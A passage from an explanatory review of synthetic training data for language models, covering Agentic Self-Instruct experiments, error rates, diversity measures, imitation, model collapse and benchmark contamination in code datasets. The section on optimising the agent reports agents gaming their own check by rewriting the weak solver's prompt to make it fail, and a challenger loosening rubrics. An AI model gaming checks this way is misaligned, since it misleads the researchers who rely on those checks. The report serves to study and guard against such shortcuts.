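| Qwen3.5 4B, untrained | 0.280 | 0.167 | 0.245 |
| Qwen3.5 397B, untrained | 0.404 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| 4B, trained on baseline questions | 0.377 | 0.253 | 0.343 |
| 4B, trained on loop questions | 0.441 | 0.315 | 0.393 |

This answers much of the worry about Kimi, because people wrote these questions and rubrics, and a model from another company reached the same ranking. Akyürek and colleagues also checked automatic grading on 101 PRBench tasks. They found that GPT-4.1 agreed with legal and financial experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other, but they didn't report the same check for Kimi or GPT-5.

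The small model's win over one 100 times its size is less impressive than it sounds, because the large model had no extra training on rubric-graded legal questions. Training on the baseline questions alone brought the small model most of the way to the large model's level. This accounted for about 60% of the small model's total gain of 0.161 with GPT-5 grading, and the loop added the rest.

PRBench is also not fully independent of the pipeline. The team's prompt for the legal judge gives performance on PRBench as the goal. The challenger's prompt describes the benchmark and includes both solvers' scores on it, though as "calibration anchors, not targets to chase". The loop's questions were also closer in length to PRBench's fairly short prompts, averaging 900 characters compared with 1,569 for the baseline's. The team calls this incidental, but it instructed the orchestrator to send back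 any question longer than 1,000 characters. Some of the loop's advantage may therefore come from matching the benchmark's format.

The baseline's 2,800 legal questions were a random sample from a pool of 5,700. The team could have added another baseline using the 2,800 questions from that pool on which the weak solver's scores varied most, with no further rounds of writing. Yu and colleagues had already shown that filtering alone can add several points. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the gain required a loop that learns from its failures and how much could have come from selecting better questions.

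### Mathematics: smaller gains

For mathematics and physics, the team started from an existing set of problems that several of its members had helped make with a chain-of-thought method. These problems have definite answers, so the rule counts correct attempts. It keeps a problem only if the weak solver gets at most one of four attempts right and the strong solver gets at least three right.

The team again trained the 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO, this time on the original problems, the loop's problems or both. The validation set contains held-out problems from both sources. The Principia benchmark has 2,113 problems from existing human-written benchmarks. Scores are the percentage of correct answers, averaged over eight attempts.

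| Training data | Examples | Validation set | Principia benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 68.7 | 50.4 |
| Original problems | 9,000 | 71.1 | 51.1 |
| Loop problems | 9,000 | 71.9 | 51.5 |
| Both | 18,000 | 71.4 | 51.2 |

On the outside benchmark, the model scored less than 0.4 points higher after training on the loop's data than after training on the original problems. That difference is about eight problems and could easily be due to chance. When the team instead counted how many problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts, training on the original problems gave a very slightly better result.

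Part of the explanation may be that the loop's problems were easier than they looked. The rule requires the weak solver to fail at least three times out of four, yet the untrained model got 52% of the held-out problems right. Four attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. A model that solves a problem half the time will get at most one of four right in 31% of cases, and the loop keeps proposing problems until one passes. Timeouts could also have made problems look harder, because the orchestrator's instructions count empty answers as failures when the connection is working.

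Much of the improvement also came from the model finishing its answers within the limit of 65,536 tokens. Before training, 24% of its answers on the validation set ran out of tokens before reaching a conclusion. After training on the loop's problems, only 4% did. Among answers to the loop's own problems that changed from wrong to right, 55% had previously run out of tokens. Self-Instruct had likewise improved GPT-3 largely by teaching it to stop. Reasoning more concisely is useful, but it didn't help much on the Principia benchmark, where the share of unfinished answers fell by 15 points and accuracy rose by only 1.

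### Optimising the agent, and its shortcuts

Kulikov and colleagues also had models improve the loop's prompts, as Zeng and colleagues had done with the prompts for evolving instructions. The optimiser keeps a population of prompt versions and picks one to improve, with probability proportional to exp(score / 0.1). A version that succeeds 80% of the time is therefore about seven times as likely to be picked as one that succeeds 60% of the time. Kimi runs the chosen version on some papers, reads the transcripts to diagnose failures and edits the prompts. The new version joins the population only if it beats its parent on papers held back for validation.

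After 233 attempts, 126 of them successful, the share of questions that met the acceptance criteria rose from 62.1% to 79.6%. In its April article, Meta reported the same number of attempts and successes, but a rise from 12.8% to 42.4%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, though some of it may be because the later evaluation allowed six hours per session.

Some of the changes fixed simple faults, such as weights in a format that the grading script couldn't read. Others required the challenger to keep the paper's solution out of the context and to reject any question that a solver could answer without reading the paper. Since the solvers never read the paper, that last rule could easily favour questions about facts that only a larger model has learned.

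The optimiser also removed all negative criteria from the rubrics, because they had often lowered the strong solver's score without separating the two models better. The team calls this a counter-intuitive discovery. The change may be sensible, but it also makes the strong solver's threshold easier to reach, and an answer no longer loses points for adding a false claim to several true ones. The team reports only the acceptance rate, not the results of training a student on the optimised agent's questions, so it is unclear whether the new prompts produce better training data.

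Kulikov and colleagues caught agents cheating. In some runs, the agent changed the weak solver's prompt to tell it to be weak, which makes almost any question appear to separate the two models. The team partly fixed this by making the agent follow a more rigid sequence of steps. The printed prompts also contain several rules against shortcuts. The orchestrator must use a supplied script to test every question that passes the verifier, and in mathematics it may not run the solvers itself or guess how they would answer. In legal tasks, the judge must watch for a challenger that raises the weak solver's score by loosening the rubric. These rules depend partly on the agent obeying its instructions, and the team plans to investigate stronger safeguards before giving the agent more freedom.

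## Wrong answers, sameness and imitation

Agentic Self-Instruct uses most of the model calls in a round to check the question. The original Self-Instruct filter removed badly formed and contradictory examples but couldn't detect wrong answers that looked normal, so Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of 200 generated instructions afterwards, with one instance each. One of the researchers judged every part of each example.

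### How much of the data is wrong

Of the 200 instructions, 92% described a valid task. The input suited the instruction in 79% of cases, but only 58% of the outputs were correct and acceptable, and 54% of the examples were valid in every part. With a sample this small, the true share of correct outputs could easily be anywhere from 51% to 65%, and the only judge had helped to design the method, which isn't ideal. Even so, at least a third of the outputs were probably wrong. If the sample's 42% error rate held across all 82,439 instances, about 35,000 outputs would be wrong.

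GPT-3 still improved a great deal after training on this data. Wang and colleagues explain that most of the faulty examples had the right format or were partly correct. This fits the evidence that GPT-3 mainly learned to answer and then stop, since it could learn this as well from a wrong answer that was short and on topic as from a right one. The errors probably limited the improvement somewhat, since GPT-3 did better after training on outputs that InstructGPT-003 had rewritten, though those may have been better in other ways too.

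Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of errors more directly in *When Does Generating More Help?*. They had DeepSeek-V3.1, a large model, answer about 2,000 graduate-level physics questions, then tuned Qwen2 7B on the responses. In one version, they kept only the responses whose final answer matched the known one, as judged by another model, and 3.3% of the training responses were wrong. Without this filter, 43.2% were wrong, yet Qwen2 7B's best score was 0.3 percentage points higher.

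That comparison mixes two changes, because dropping the check also brought back all the hard questions for which DeepSeek hadn't produced enough correct responses. When the researchers dropped the check but kept the same questions, 15.4% of the responses were wrong and the best score fell by 0.5 points, about as much as scores varied between training runs.

The effect is probably this small partly because the standard loss counts every token of the response. A long solution that goes wrong near the end is still mostly sound reasoning, and DeepSeek is much stronger than the student, so even its failed attempts may be worth copying. A one-line answer that names the wrong capital city, however, contains nothing worth learning except the format.

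Errors probably matter more when a model trains on its own output, because it has no better solver to learn from. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) studies that case and cites experiments in which training on a verified subset worked much better than training on unverified data, and sometimes better than training on the full human-written dataset.

Harder instructions make wrong answers more common. Suppose a generator gets each step of a calculation right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It will solve 90% of two-step problems but only 66% of eight-step ones. Evolving an instruction often adds steps, and the discard rules in *WizardLM* don't check whether the answers are correct.

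Some subjects allow better checks. A script can run generated code against unit tests, and a calculator or code interpreter can redo the arithmetic. But the code checks depend on the tests, and a generator that misreads a problem may write tests with the same mistake.

Where no such tool exists, a developer can use the most common of several answers from the model, much as in chain-of-thought Self-Instruct. This helps only if the model is usually right. If its mistakes are independent, a model that answers true-or-false questions correctly 60% of the time will be right in 68% of five-answer majority votes. A model that is right 40% of the time will be right in only 32% of them. Voting therefore makes the data worse on the questions that most need a check.

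Strict checking also makes the data easier. In the physics experiment, at least 64% of DeepSeek's wrong responses must have come from questions that the check had removed entirely. A developer who evolves instructions to make them harder and then keeps only those with reliable answers will lose many of the hardest ones.

### More data from the same source

Correct data can still be repetitive. Guo and colleagues designed their study mainly to distinguish between two ways of enlarging a dataset. The first is to collect more responses to the same questions from the same teacher. The second is to add another teacher or questions from outside the existing pool.

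Their model of the first case treats the source as a large collection of things that a student could learn, such as skills or ways of reasoning. Each has some probability q of appearing in one round of responses, so the chance that it is still missing after r rounds is (1 − q)^r. Something with q = 0.3 is almost certain to appear within 32 rounds. Something with q = 0.01 has a 72% chance of still being missing, and anything the teacher never produces will be missing however many responses it gives. If rare items follow a power law, the student's accuracy is roughly

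P(r) = P∞ − A / r^α

where P∞ is the highest accuracy that this source can produce, and the researchers estimate P∞, A and α from the results.

The experiments used mathematics as well as physics, with two teachers and two students. When Llama 3.1 8B learned mathematics from DeepSeek's responses, its accuracy rose from 29.3% with one response per question to 31.8% with two, 36.7% with 16 and 38.6% with 32. The second response added 2.5 points, more than the 1.9 points added by the last 16 combined.

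The evidence for a definite ceiling is weaker. The formula, when fitted to the results for up to 16 responses, predicted accuracy at 32 with an average error of 0.45 points over eight combinations of subject, teacher and student. A straight line on a logarithmic scale, which has no ceiling, had an average error of 0.54 points. Both describe diminishing returns, and their errors are too close to give much reason to prefer one.

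Guo and colleagues then compared datasets of equal size that had either more questions or more responses per question. In mathematics, for example, they could make about 14,700 examples by taking 8 responses to each of 1,833 questions or 32 responses to each question in a random quarter of them. In mathematics the choice made little difference with small datasets, but the full set of questions was better with large ones. In physics the full set was better at every size. On a mixed collection of science and technology problems, new questions with one response each also beat extra responses to a fixed set of 80,000 or 160,000 questions, and the lead widened as the data grew.

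Questions that a model derived from existing ones did not have the same benefit. The researchers used an instruction-evolving prompt to have DeepSeek write about four times as many questions as they had started with. With the same number of responses per question, the student did better when trained on the new questions, but it also had about four times as many training examples. When the number of examples was equal, training on more responses to the original questions worked better.

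This experiment is a reason for caution about Evol-Instruct, but it doesn't test whether harder questions help. The prompt asked for a new question of similar difficulty, which resembles in-breadth evolving. DeepSeek also wrote the reference answers to its own questions, and some of those answers were probably wrong.

Making the responses more varied didn't help either. When the teacher answered as a randomly chosen persona, its responses to the same physics question shared fewer words, but the student's best score fell by 0.8 points. In mathematics, the researchers tried eight changes to the basic method, including different sampling temperatures (settings that control randomness) and selecting the responses least like each other. Averaged over all dataset sizes, the results ranged from 1.0 point worse to 0.35 points better than the basic method.

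The variety of the questions seems to matter much more. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, varied it while keeping the amount of data roughly constant. GPT-4.1 wrote problems similar to a seed set of between 0.1% and 10% of the GSM8K training problems, and GPT-5.2 wrote the solutions. The seed sets ranged from about 7 problems with 999 rewrites each to about 740 with 9 each.

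To measure variety, they turned each text into a vector and compared every dataset with a reference set, which had one rewrite of every GSM8K training problem. Their two measures are

fidelity = exp(−N / κ)

diversity = exp(−(W − N) / κ)

N is the average distance from a synthetic item to the nearest reference item. W is the average distance under the best matching that uses the whole reference set. κ is the average distance between reference items, which sets the scale.

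In a simple case, two reference items lie on a line at 0 and 10, which makes κ = 5 (the average includes each item's zero distance to itself). If both synthetic items are at 1, each is 1 away from its nearest reference item, so N = 1. But one of them has to be paired with the item at 10, so W = (1 + 9) / 2 = 5. Fidelity is 0.82, but diversity is only 0.45. Moving one synthetic item to 9 leaves fidelity unchanged and raises diversity to 1.

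Wang, Manole and colleagues then tuned Llama 3.2 1B on each of the seven datasets and tested it on GSM8K. The student's accuracy correlated with diversity (0.973) but had no statistically significant correlation with fidelity. A 3-billion-parameter student also did better with more seeds.

Since the datasets were about the same size, this is good evidence that a student needs different problems, not just variations on a few. It is weaker evidence for the measure itself, because the datasets differed mainly in the number of seeds, and anything that rises with that number would also correlate with accuracy. A harder test would be to use the measure to predict which of two unrelated datasets will produce the better student.

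In this experiment, the 1B student did better after training on the fully synthetic reference set than after training on the original GSM8K problems, although this may be because GPT-5.2's solutions were better to learn from.

### Copying the style without the ability

A student model trained on varied, good responses can still learn less than it appears to. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations and answers that others had collected or posted online. About 70 crowdworkers compared the models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated about 70% of the best model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

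On the benchmarks MMLU, HumanEval and Natural Questions (a test of factual knowledge), however, the tuned models did no better than the untuned ones, and sometimes worse. More training data didn't change this, but a larger base model did.

The students had learned to imitate ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also used one 13% of the time before tuning and 81% after, close to the 83% for a second response from ChatGPT. The students' answers were also similar to ChatGPT's in length and authoritative tone. In one example, the student compared two reinforcement-learning algorithms using the same format as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but described the algorithms incorrectly. Crowdworkers without specialist knowledge could easily miss the errors.

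Imitation worked better for a narrow task. Gudibande and colleagues took ten example questions from Natural Questions and had ChatGPT generate 6,000 similar ones with short answers, much as Self-Instruct does. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
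| Generated trivia questions | 22 | 27 |

The researchers see this as evidence that copying one skill is far easier than copying all of a model's abilities. Some of the differences may come from format, because the benchmark requires an exact match with a short reference answer. A student trained on long conversations could lose points for wordy answers, and one trained on answers of a few words could score higher without having more knowledge.

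Later results on reasoning suggest that the paper's conclusion was too broad. Evol-Instruct and *Orca-Math* both produced large gains on GSM8K, where a confident tone doesn't raise the score because each problem has a fixed answer. Gudibande and colleagues had themselves expected broad imitation to need far larger and more diverse datasets, and Orca-3's training set was both.

The conclusion has held up better for knowledge than for reasoning. Orca-3 improved on most reasoning tests but not on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. Gudibande and colleagues also repeat a warning that even correct answers can do harm, because a student model trained on facts it hasn't learned may learn to guess confidently.

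### Repeated training on model output

Imitation is a single step from teacher to student. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when each model trains on the output of the one before. The paper calls the result model collapse. At first, models lose information about rare cases in the tails of the original data. Later, their output may bear little resemblance to that data, often with much less variation.

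Three kinds of error build up over the generations. Each model trains on a finite sample, it may be unable to represent the true distribution exactly, and the training procedure is imperfect. Sampling error is the main one and would cause collapse even without the other two. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and each generation trains on 1,000 documents sampled from the last. The chance that the first sample misses the fact entirely is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If the next model learns only from that sample, neither it nor later generations can recover the fact.

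The language experiment used OPT-125m, a very small model from Meta. The researchers tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it write a dataset of the same size, tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later models wrote more text to which the first model would have given a high probability, but they also wrote some that it would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance dropped only slightly.

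Most of the debate since then has been about that last condition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that many well-known studies delete all earlier data after each generation, which developers don't do in practice. In the example above, the fact survives if the original documents stay in the training set, although its share shrinks as synthetic documents pile up. According to *Technohybridism* (2026), Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that collapse is avoidable when synthetic data accumulate beside real data instead of replacing them.

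Much of the remaining disagreement comes from definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight meanings of "model collapse". In a 2023 image experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the model had become worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the same graph and concluded the model had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

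Even a single paper can describe more than one kind of model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues prove that if each generation fits a bell curve to a sample from the previous one, the curve's spread shrinks to zero and its expected distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the unlimited growth comes from the average drifting at random, not from the loss of rare cases.

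The most alarming recent claims also depend on the definition of collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) holds that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% can stop a model from improving further. This doesn't contradict the results on accumulating data, because a model can stop benefiting from more data without getting steadily worse from one generation to the next. But it does mean that keeping the original data doesn't fully solve the problem.

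There is now good evidence that runaway collapse is avoidable, but the loss of variety is still a problem. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) cites language-model experiments in which the range of words, sentence structures and meanings narrowed with each generation of training on synthetic data. Schaeffer and colleagues think the catastrophic predictions are overstated, but they also regard the threat to rare cases as real.

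Most instruction-data methods train a student on a generator's output only once, so the collapse experiments don't apply to them directly. But rare cases can also be lost in that single step, and the losses add up if the student later becomes a generator or its output enters the next model's training data. The rare cases might be requests that involve unusual professions or less common languages. A model could get worse at these while its average benchmark score stays the same.

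### Which generator suits which student

Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* that the quality of a dataset depends on the student model as well as the data. They had four models, including the student itself, write text with no prompt, and then tuned the student, Qwen2.5 0.5B, on about 5 million tokens from each.

The student gained most from its own text, followed by text from Qwen2.5 7B, a larger model of the same generation. Text from Qwen3 8B helped less, although that model is newer and more capable. Text from Llama 3.2 1B helped least and often did harm, especially in mathematics and code. The largest gain on GSM8K faded as training continued. Ordinary text of the same length gave no gain on GSM8K.

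Alemohammad and colleagues tested two simpler explanations. Text less similar to GSM8K questions helped on that benchmark as much as more similar text did. How predictable the text was for the student didn't matter either. At one temperature setting, the student's own text and Llama's were almost equally hard for it to predict, but only its own text was useful. The researchers think self-generated text strengthens abilities the student already has, but they didn't measure how this happens inside the model.

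In the reverse experiment, Llama 3.2 1B did no better when trained on text from Qwen2.5 0.5B than when trained on its own, so Qwen's text isn't better for every model. But Llama's own text improved its results only on some multiple-choice tests, not in mathematics or code. The benefit of self-training evidently varies a lot between models.

The full ranking of four sources comes from one student model with half a billion parameters, and the researchers warn against treating it as universal. The data were also free-running text rather than requests with responses, so they contained no worked solutions to problems the student had failed to solve.

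The results look different when the data contain solutions. Guo and colleagues trained two students on responses from two teachers, keeping only responses that passed the answer check. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 32 responses per question.

| Student | Teacher | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.4 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | 33.8 | 26.2 |
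| Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.6 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 72B | 34.0 | 26.7 |

The Qwen student scored 8.6 points higher in mathematics and 4 points higher in physics with DeepSeek as its teacher than with a teacher from its own family. DeepSeek's advantage may come partly from the questions, since a stronger teacher produces enough correct responses to more of the hard ones. Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 are also different generations, and in the smaller experiment, text from a different Qwen generation helped less. Still, a developer who has a much stronger teacher and a way to check its answers has little reason to reject that teacher for being from another family.

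## How benchmark questions get into generated data

Benchmark questions can end up in generated data without anyone cheating. They can be among the seed instructions, or the generator can reproduce questions it memorized in training. Evolving a contaminated dataset can carry them into the datasets made from it. A generator can also write them by coincidence when a subject has few natural questions. Developers sometimes ask for data that resembles a test.

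### Test questions among the seeds

A careful developer uses only a benchmark's training questions as seeds, as the *Orca-Math* team did with GSM8K. But some of a benchmark's test questions can be almost the same as its training questions. Yang and colleagues found that 79 of the 5,000 test questions in MATH, a set of competition problems, had a rephrased version among its 7,500 training questions. For example, one test question is how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and one training question is how many positive three-digit numbers are divisible by 11.

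Yang and colleagues also found two age puzzles in GSM8K that differ only in their names and numbers. In the training question, Diane is 16, and when she turns 30 she will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's. In the test question, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. The answer to both is the sum of the other two people's current ages. A generator that varies the Diane problem could easily write an equivalent of the Emil problem without access to it. They leave open whether such pairs count as contamination, but the pairs probably do under Spiesberger and colleagues' definition of a semantic duplicate.

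Datasets that combine many sources can contain more test questions. MathInstruct, which has 262,000 examples and draws on MATH, matched 769 of the MATH test questions, or 15.4%. That is nearly ten times as many as the MATH training set matched, so most of the matches cannot have come from it.

Requests from real users can also contain test questions, because some people try out chatbots by pasting in benchmark items. *Tulu 3* (2024) warns that collections of real conversations, such as ShareGPT and WildChat, are likely to overlap with tests. About 9% of the prompts in JailbreakTrigger, a safety test, overlapped with WildChat's GPT-4 conversations. The *WizardLM* team used ShareGPT requests as seeds in one experiment, so any test questions among them could have been evolved too. The effect on general knowledge tests seems to have been small, though. In a published set of 143,000 WizardLM examples,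 Yang and colleagues found rephrased versions of 75 MMLU questions, about 0.5% of the test.

### Questions that the generator remembers

Clean seeds don't help if the generator learned the benchmark during its own training. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand to avoid this, but later models could train on the published problems. Matton, Sherborne and colleagues searched GitHub for HumanEval's prompts and found every one at least 43 times, with a median of 99 (*On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, 2024). According to Yang and colleagues, OpenAI reported that 25% of HumanEval was in GPT-4's training data.

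OpenAI hasn't published GPT-3.5's training data, so the evidence for that model is indirect. *EvoCodeBench* (2024) used a detector that estimates whether a model has trained on a benchmark or variants of it. The detector estimated a leak ratio of 41% for GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, compared with ratios below 3% on EvoCodeBench's new problems.

Matton and colleagues tested a major commercial model's memory more directly by giving it only the first part of some HumanEval prompts. They cut off a prompt for a function that checks whether a string is "happy" just before the definition. The model supplied the missing definition, which is that the string must have at least three letters and every three consecutive letters must be distinct. That would be hard to guess. The model recalled another prompt only partially. It correctly continued a request to count something in a string with "uppercase vowels",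 but left out that only even positions count. For that prompt, the researchers had also told the model that the text came from HumanEval.

A generator with this kind of memory could write the happy-string problem when asked for a new string exercise, and a person reading the data would have no particular reason to suspect that it came from a benchmark.

CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 coding examples, might be a case of this. Text-davinci-003 wrote it with the Self-Instruct recipe, starting from only 21 seed tasks, as Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *Magicoder*. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each HumanEval problem with the most similar CodeAlpaca item, and found rephrased versions of 21 of the 164 problems, or 12.8% (the match with the number of seeds is a coincidence). These items make up only about 0.1% of CodeAlpaca, so someone reading a random sample would probably miss them.

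In Yang and colleagues' example, the HumanEval problem is to write a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n. The CodeAlpaca item is the same task with a different function name and procedure. Text-davinci-003 may have memorized the HumanEval problem, but it could have generated the item without having seen that problem, because this is one of the most common exercises in programming.

### A subject with few questions

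Rosetta Code, a website where volunteers solve standard programming tasks in many languages, gives some idea of how much overlap to expect by coincidence. Yang and colleagues ran the same check on it and several other datasets. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Dataset | Items | HumanEval problems matched | Matches per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAlpaca | 20,000 | 21 | 1.1 |
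| CodeExercise-Python | 27,000 | 26 | 1.0 |
| Rosetta Code | 4,260 | 4 | 0.9 |
| Evol-Instruct-Code | 78,300 | 13 | 0.2 |

CodeAlpaca matched HumanEval at about the same rate as Rosetta Code. Rosetta Code had only four matches, so its true rate could easily be half or double the observed rate. Still, 20,000 ordinary programming exercises might produce roughly as many matches as CodeAlpaca's 21, without a model recalling any HumanEval questions.

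Matton and colleagues suggest that coincidence could also explain overlap in larger datasets. There are only so many short, self-contained programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and a generator that writes a hundred thousand may cover most of them. Whether the student then memorises the answers or learns to solve the problems makes little difference, because it will do well on nearly any problem of that type. Its score would be a fair measure of its ability at short exercises, but a poor measure of its ability at other kinds of programming.

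### From CodeAlpaca to evolved code

CodeAlpaca's matches may also have entered WizardCoder's training data. Luo and colleagues used CodeAlpaca's 20,000 examples as seeds and trained WizardCoder on both the seeds and their evolved versions.

Evolving often adds to a question without removing anything. In one example, the starting question asks for a database query that selects every item in the category "clothes". After three rounds, the query must also filter by brand, price and colour, sort the results and return the first ten, but the original request is still there word for word. A student model that can answer the final version can also answer the original, so if the original had been a benchmark question, training on the evolved version would still have taught its solution. Other questions change more. A request for a program to store students and their courses had become a request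 for a library system by the third round.

Luo and colleagues used GPT-4 to look for training items that matched test problems and removed the ones it found, so some or all of CodeAlpaca's 21 matches may have been removed. On average, the evolved data were no more similar to HumanEval than the seed data were. But the seed data already contained matches, and a few close copies may not be noticeable in an average over 164 problems.

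The WizardCoder data was never released, so other developers made open versions of it. These versions differ widely in how much they overlap with HumanEval. Evol-Instruct-Code, with 78,300 items, matched 13 problems. *Tulu 3* reported that a version with about 110,000 items, which circulates under names such as evol-codealpaca and Magicoder-Evol-Instruct, overlapped with 70.7% of HumanEval, or about 116 problems.

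Several other groups reported the same problem. *WaveCoder* (2023) compared code by embedding similarity and found a "serious data leakage issue" between this dataset and HumanEval. *How Do Your Code LLMs Perform?* (2024) measured n-gram overlap with an index that was around 5% for most code datasets and 43.2% for this one. *RefineCoder* (2025) used the same index and found severe leakage with both MBPP and HumanEval.

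CodeAlpaca can't be the source of most of the 116 matches. Even if all 21 of its own matches had survived evolving, about 95 would remain unexplained. The counts come from different methods, so the subtraction is rough, but the gap is large. Coincidence doesn't explain it well either, because Evol-Instruct-Code is about 70% as large as the dataset with the 116 matches, and coincidence should have produced a similar problem there.

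The closest pairs that Matton and colleagues found show that at least some evolved items are rewritten benchmark questions. One HumanEval problem asks for a function called x_or_y, which returns x if n is prime and y if it isn't. Its two examples are x_or_y(7, 34, 12), which returns 34, and x_or_y(15, 8, 5), which returns 5. The evolved item describes the task in much more stilted language and asks for C++ instead of Python, but it has the same function name and the same two examples, with every number unchanged. Two people writing exercises about prime numbers independently wouldn't choose all the same numbers.

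Another evolved item asks the reader to complete a function "with added difficulty". The function is make_a_pile, from a HumanEval problem about stacking stones, with one extra input. The wording looks as if someone ran an evolving prompt on the HumanEval problem itself, so HumanEval questions may have been among the seeds. The generator could also have reproduced the problem from its training data, and the finished item isn't enough to tell which happened.

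### Nine points on one test and none on another

Matton and colleagues at Cohere added the 110,000 evolved examples to the training data for Command R Refresh, one of the company's models. Its score rose by 9 points on HumanEval and 2 points on MBPP, but didn't change on Less Basic Python Problems (LBPP), a new test they had built.

People with competitive programming experience wrote LBPP's 161 problems, either from scratch or with inspiration from textbooks that aren't freely available online. The team rejected about a third of the proposed problems for being unoriginal, too easy or ambiguous.

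The researchers offer two explanations for the close match between the evolved data and the older tests, and don't choose between them. Either the generated data covered the whole range of short Python problems, or test questions leaked into it. The x_or_y item shows that there was some leakage. But other pairs look like coincidence, because anyone who writes enough beginner exercises will eventually write the same ones. For example, one MBPP problem is to write a function that finds the perimeter of a square, and one evolved item is "Calculate the perimeter of a square".

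LBPP is also much harder than the older benchmarks, which could account for the flat score without either explanation. The annotators had to write problems that a strong internal model couldn't solve. All 28 models that the team tested scored lower on LBPP than on either older benchmark. GPT-4o, for example, scored 90% on HumanEval and 63% on LBPP. Among the problems that both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Command R Refresh got wrong, 21% involved two- or three-dimensional arrays and 18% involved graph algorithms. Training on short exercises could make a model better at them without helping it with problems like these. LBPP also has only 161 problems, so a real gain of 3 or 4 points could be indistinguishable from random variation.

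*How Do Your Code LLMs Perform?* reports a similar result with the same weakness. The choice of training data changed scores a lot on HumanEval and very little on LiveCodeBench, a test whose developers keep adding new problems. But LiveCodeBench was also far harder for these models. The model trained on the 110,000 evolved examples scored 68.3% on HumanEval and 15.3% on LiveCodeBench.

The difference between HumanEval and MBPP is more informative, because both consist of short and mostly simple Python problems. The gain was more than four times as large on HumanEval, whose questions the evolved data copies most closely. If training on that data had improved simple Python in general, the two scores should have risen by similar amounts. Some of the difference could come from format, since HumanEval and the copied items both give the model an unfinished function to complete, while MBPP describes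 the function in a sentence. But leakage probably accounts for a good part of the 9 points. A new test as easy as HumanEval would have been a better check than a harder one.

### Data that developers design around a test

Matton and colleagues describe HumanEval and MBPP scores as practically mandatory for anyone claiming a competitive coding model. That gives developers a reason to produce data that resembles the tests. At one extreme, a developer could have a model rephrase the test questions, as Yang and colleagues did to measure the effect. The legal version of Agentic Self-Instruct is much milder, because the challenger's prompt described PRBench but contained none of its questions.

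Developers can also steer data toward a test by choosing which version to keep. Luo and colleagues used 400 MBPP problems from outside the test set to decide when to stop evolving their data. This is normal practice and leaks no test data, but it favours data that helps with MBPP-style exercises. Matton and colleagues are more worried about developers who use HumanEval scores to choose between versions of a model. They compare this to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports the one that gives a significant result.

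*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes between copying a test and imitating it. Contamination is direct if a test item reaches the training data in any form, including a paraphrase or translation. It is distributional if the test items are new but their pattern is so common in the training data that the model can skip the reasoning the test is meant to measure. By these definitions, the x_or_y item is direct contamination, while a large set of original questions in the style of an exam could cause distributional contamination. Keeping the test secret prevents direct contamination, but it doesn't prevent distributional contamination if the style of the questions is well known.

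### Whether raw documents keep the tests out

Mitra and colleagues used no benchmark data as seeds for AgentInstruct's new pairs, which rules out one of these routes.

Filters have removed few items from generated coding data for overlap with benchmarks, but they may have missed rephrased problems. Wei, Wang and colleagues generated 75,000 coding tasks by showing a model snippets of open-source code, and their filter removed only nine items. *CodeDPO* (2024) started from about 100,000 functions in The Stack, a large collection of public code, and removed fewer than 30 items. The paper treats the seeds as safe because The Stack had already been through "rigorous" decontamination. However, Yang and colleagues found rephrased versions of 31 HumanEval problems, 18.9% of the benchmark, in a small part of The Stack. *CodeDPO*'s filter resembled the one for the StarCoder model, which, according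 to Matton and colleagues, removed only exact matches. Such a filter would miss most rephrased problems, so a low count of removed items is weak evidence that the data is clean.

Comparisons between datasets are better evidence. Wei, Wang and colleagues found that tasks generated from code snippets were less similar to HumanEval on average than tasks from either Evol-Instruct or Self-Instruct. *RefineCoder* found no leakage in its data using the same index that flagged the evolved data. Both results suggest that a generator given a snippet of real code is less likely to write standard exercises. However, Matton and colleagues report widespread similarity between the public tests and generated code data, including 238,000 tasks that also started from GitHub code.

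AgentInstruct's seeds could have contained test questions by accident. Its code came from a public collection of GitHub files, and GitHub has dozens of copies of every HumanEval prompt. Some of its text came from web pages, and *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that large web datasets contain some documents with an MMLU question and one of its answer options. This overlap had no clear effect on scores in that study, but there the documents were mixed into a huge amount of pretraining text. AgentInstruct's agents instead turn a document into questions and answers, and one of the nine agents for reading passages copies its document unchanged.

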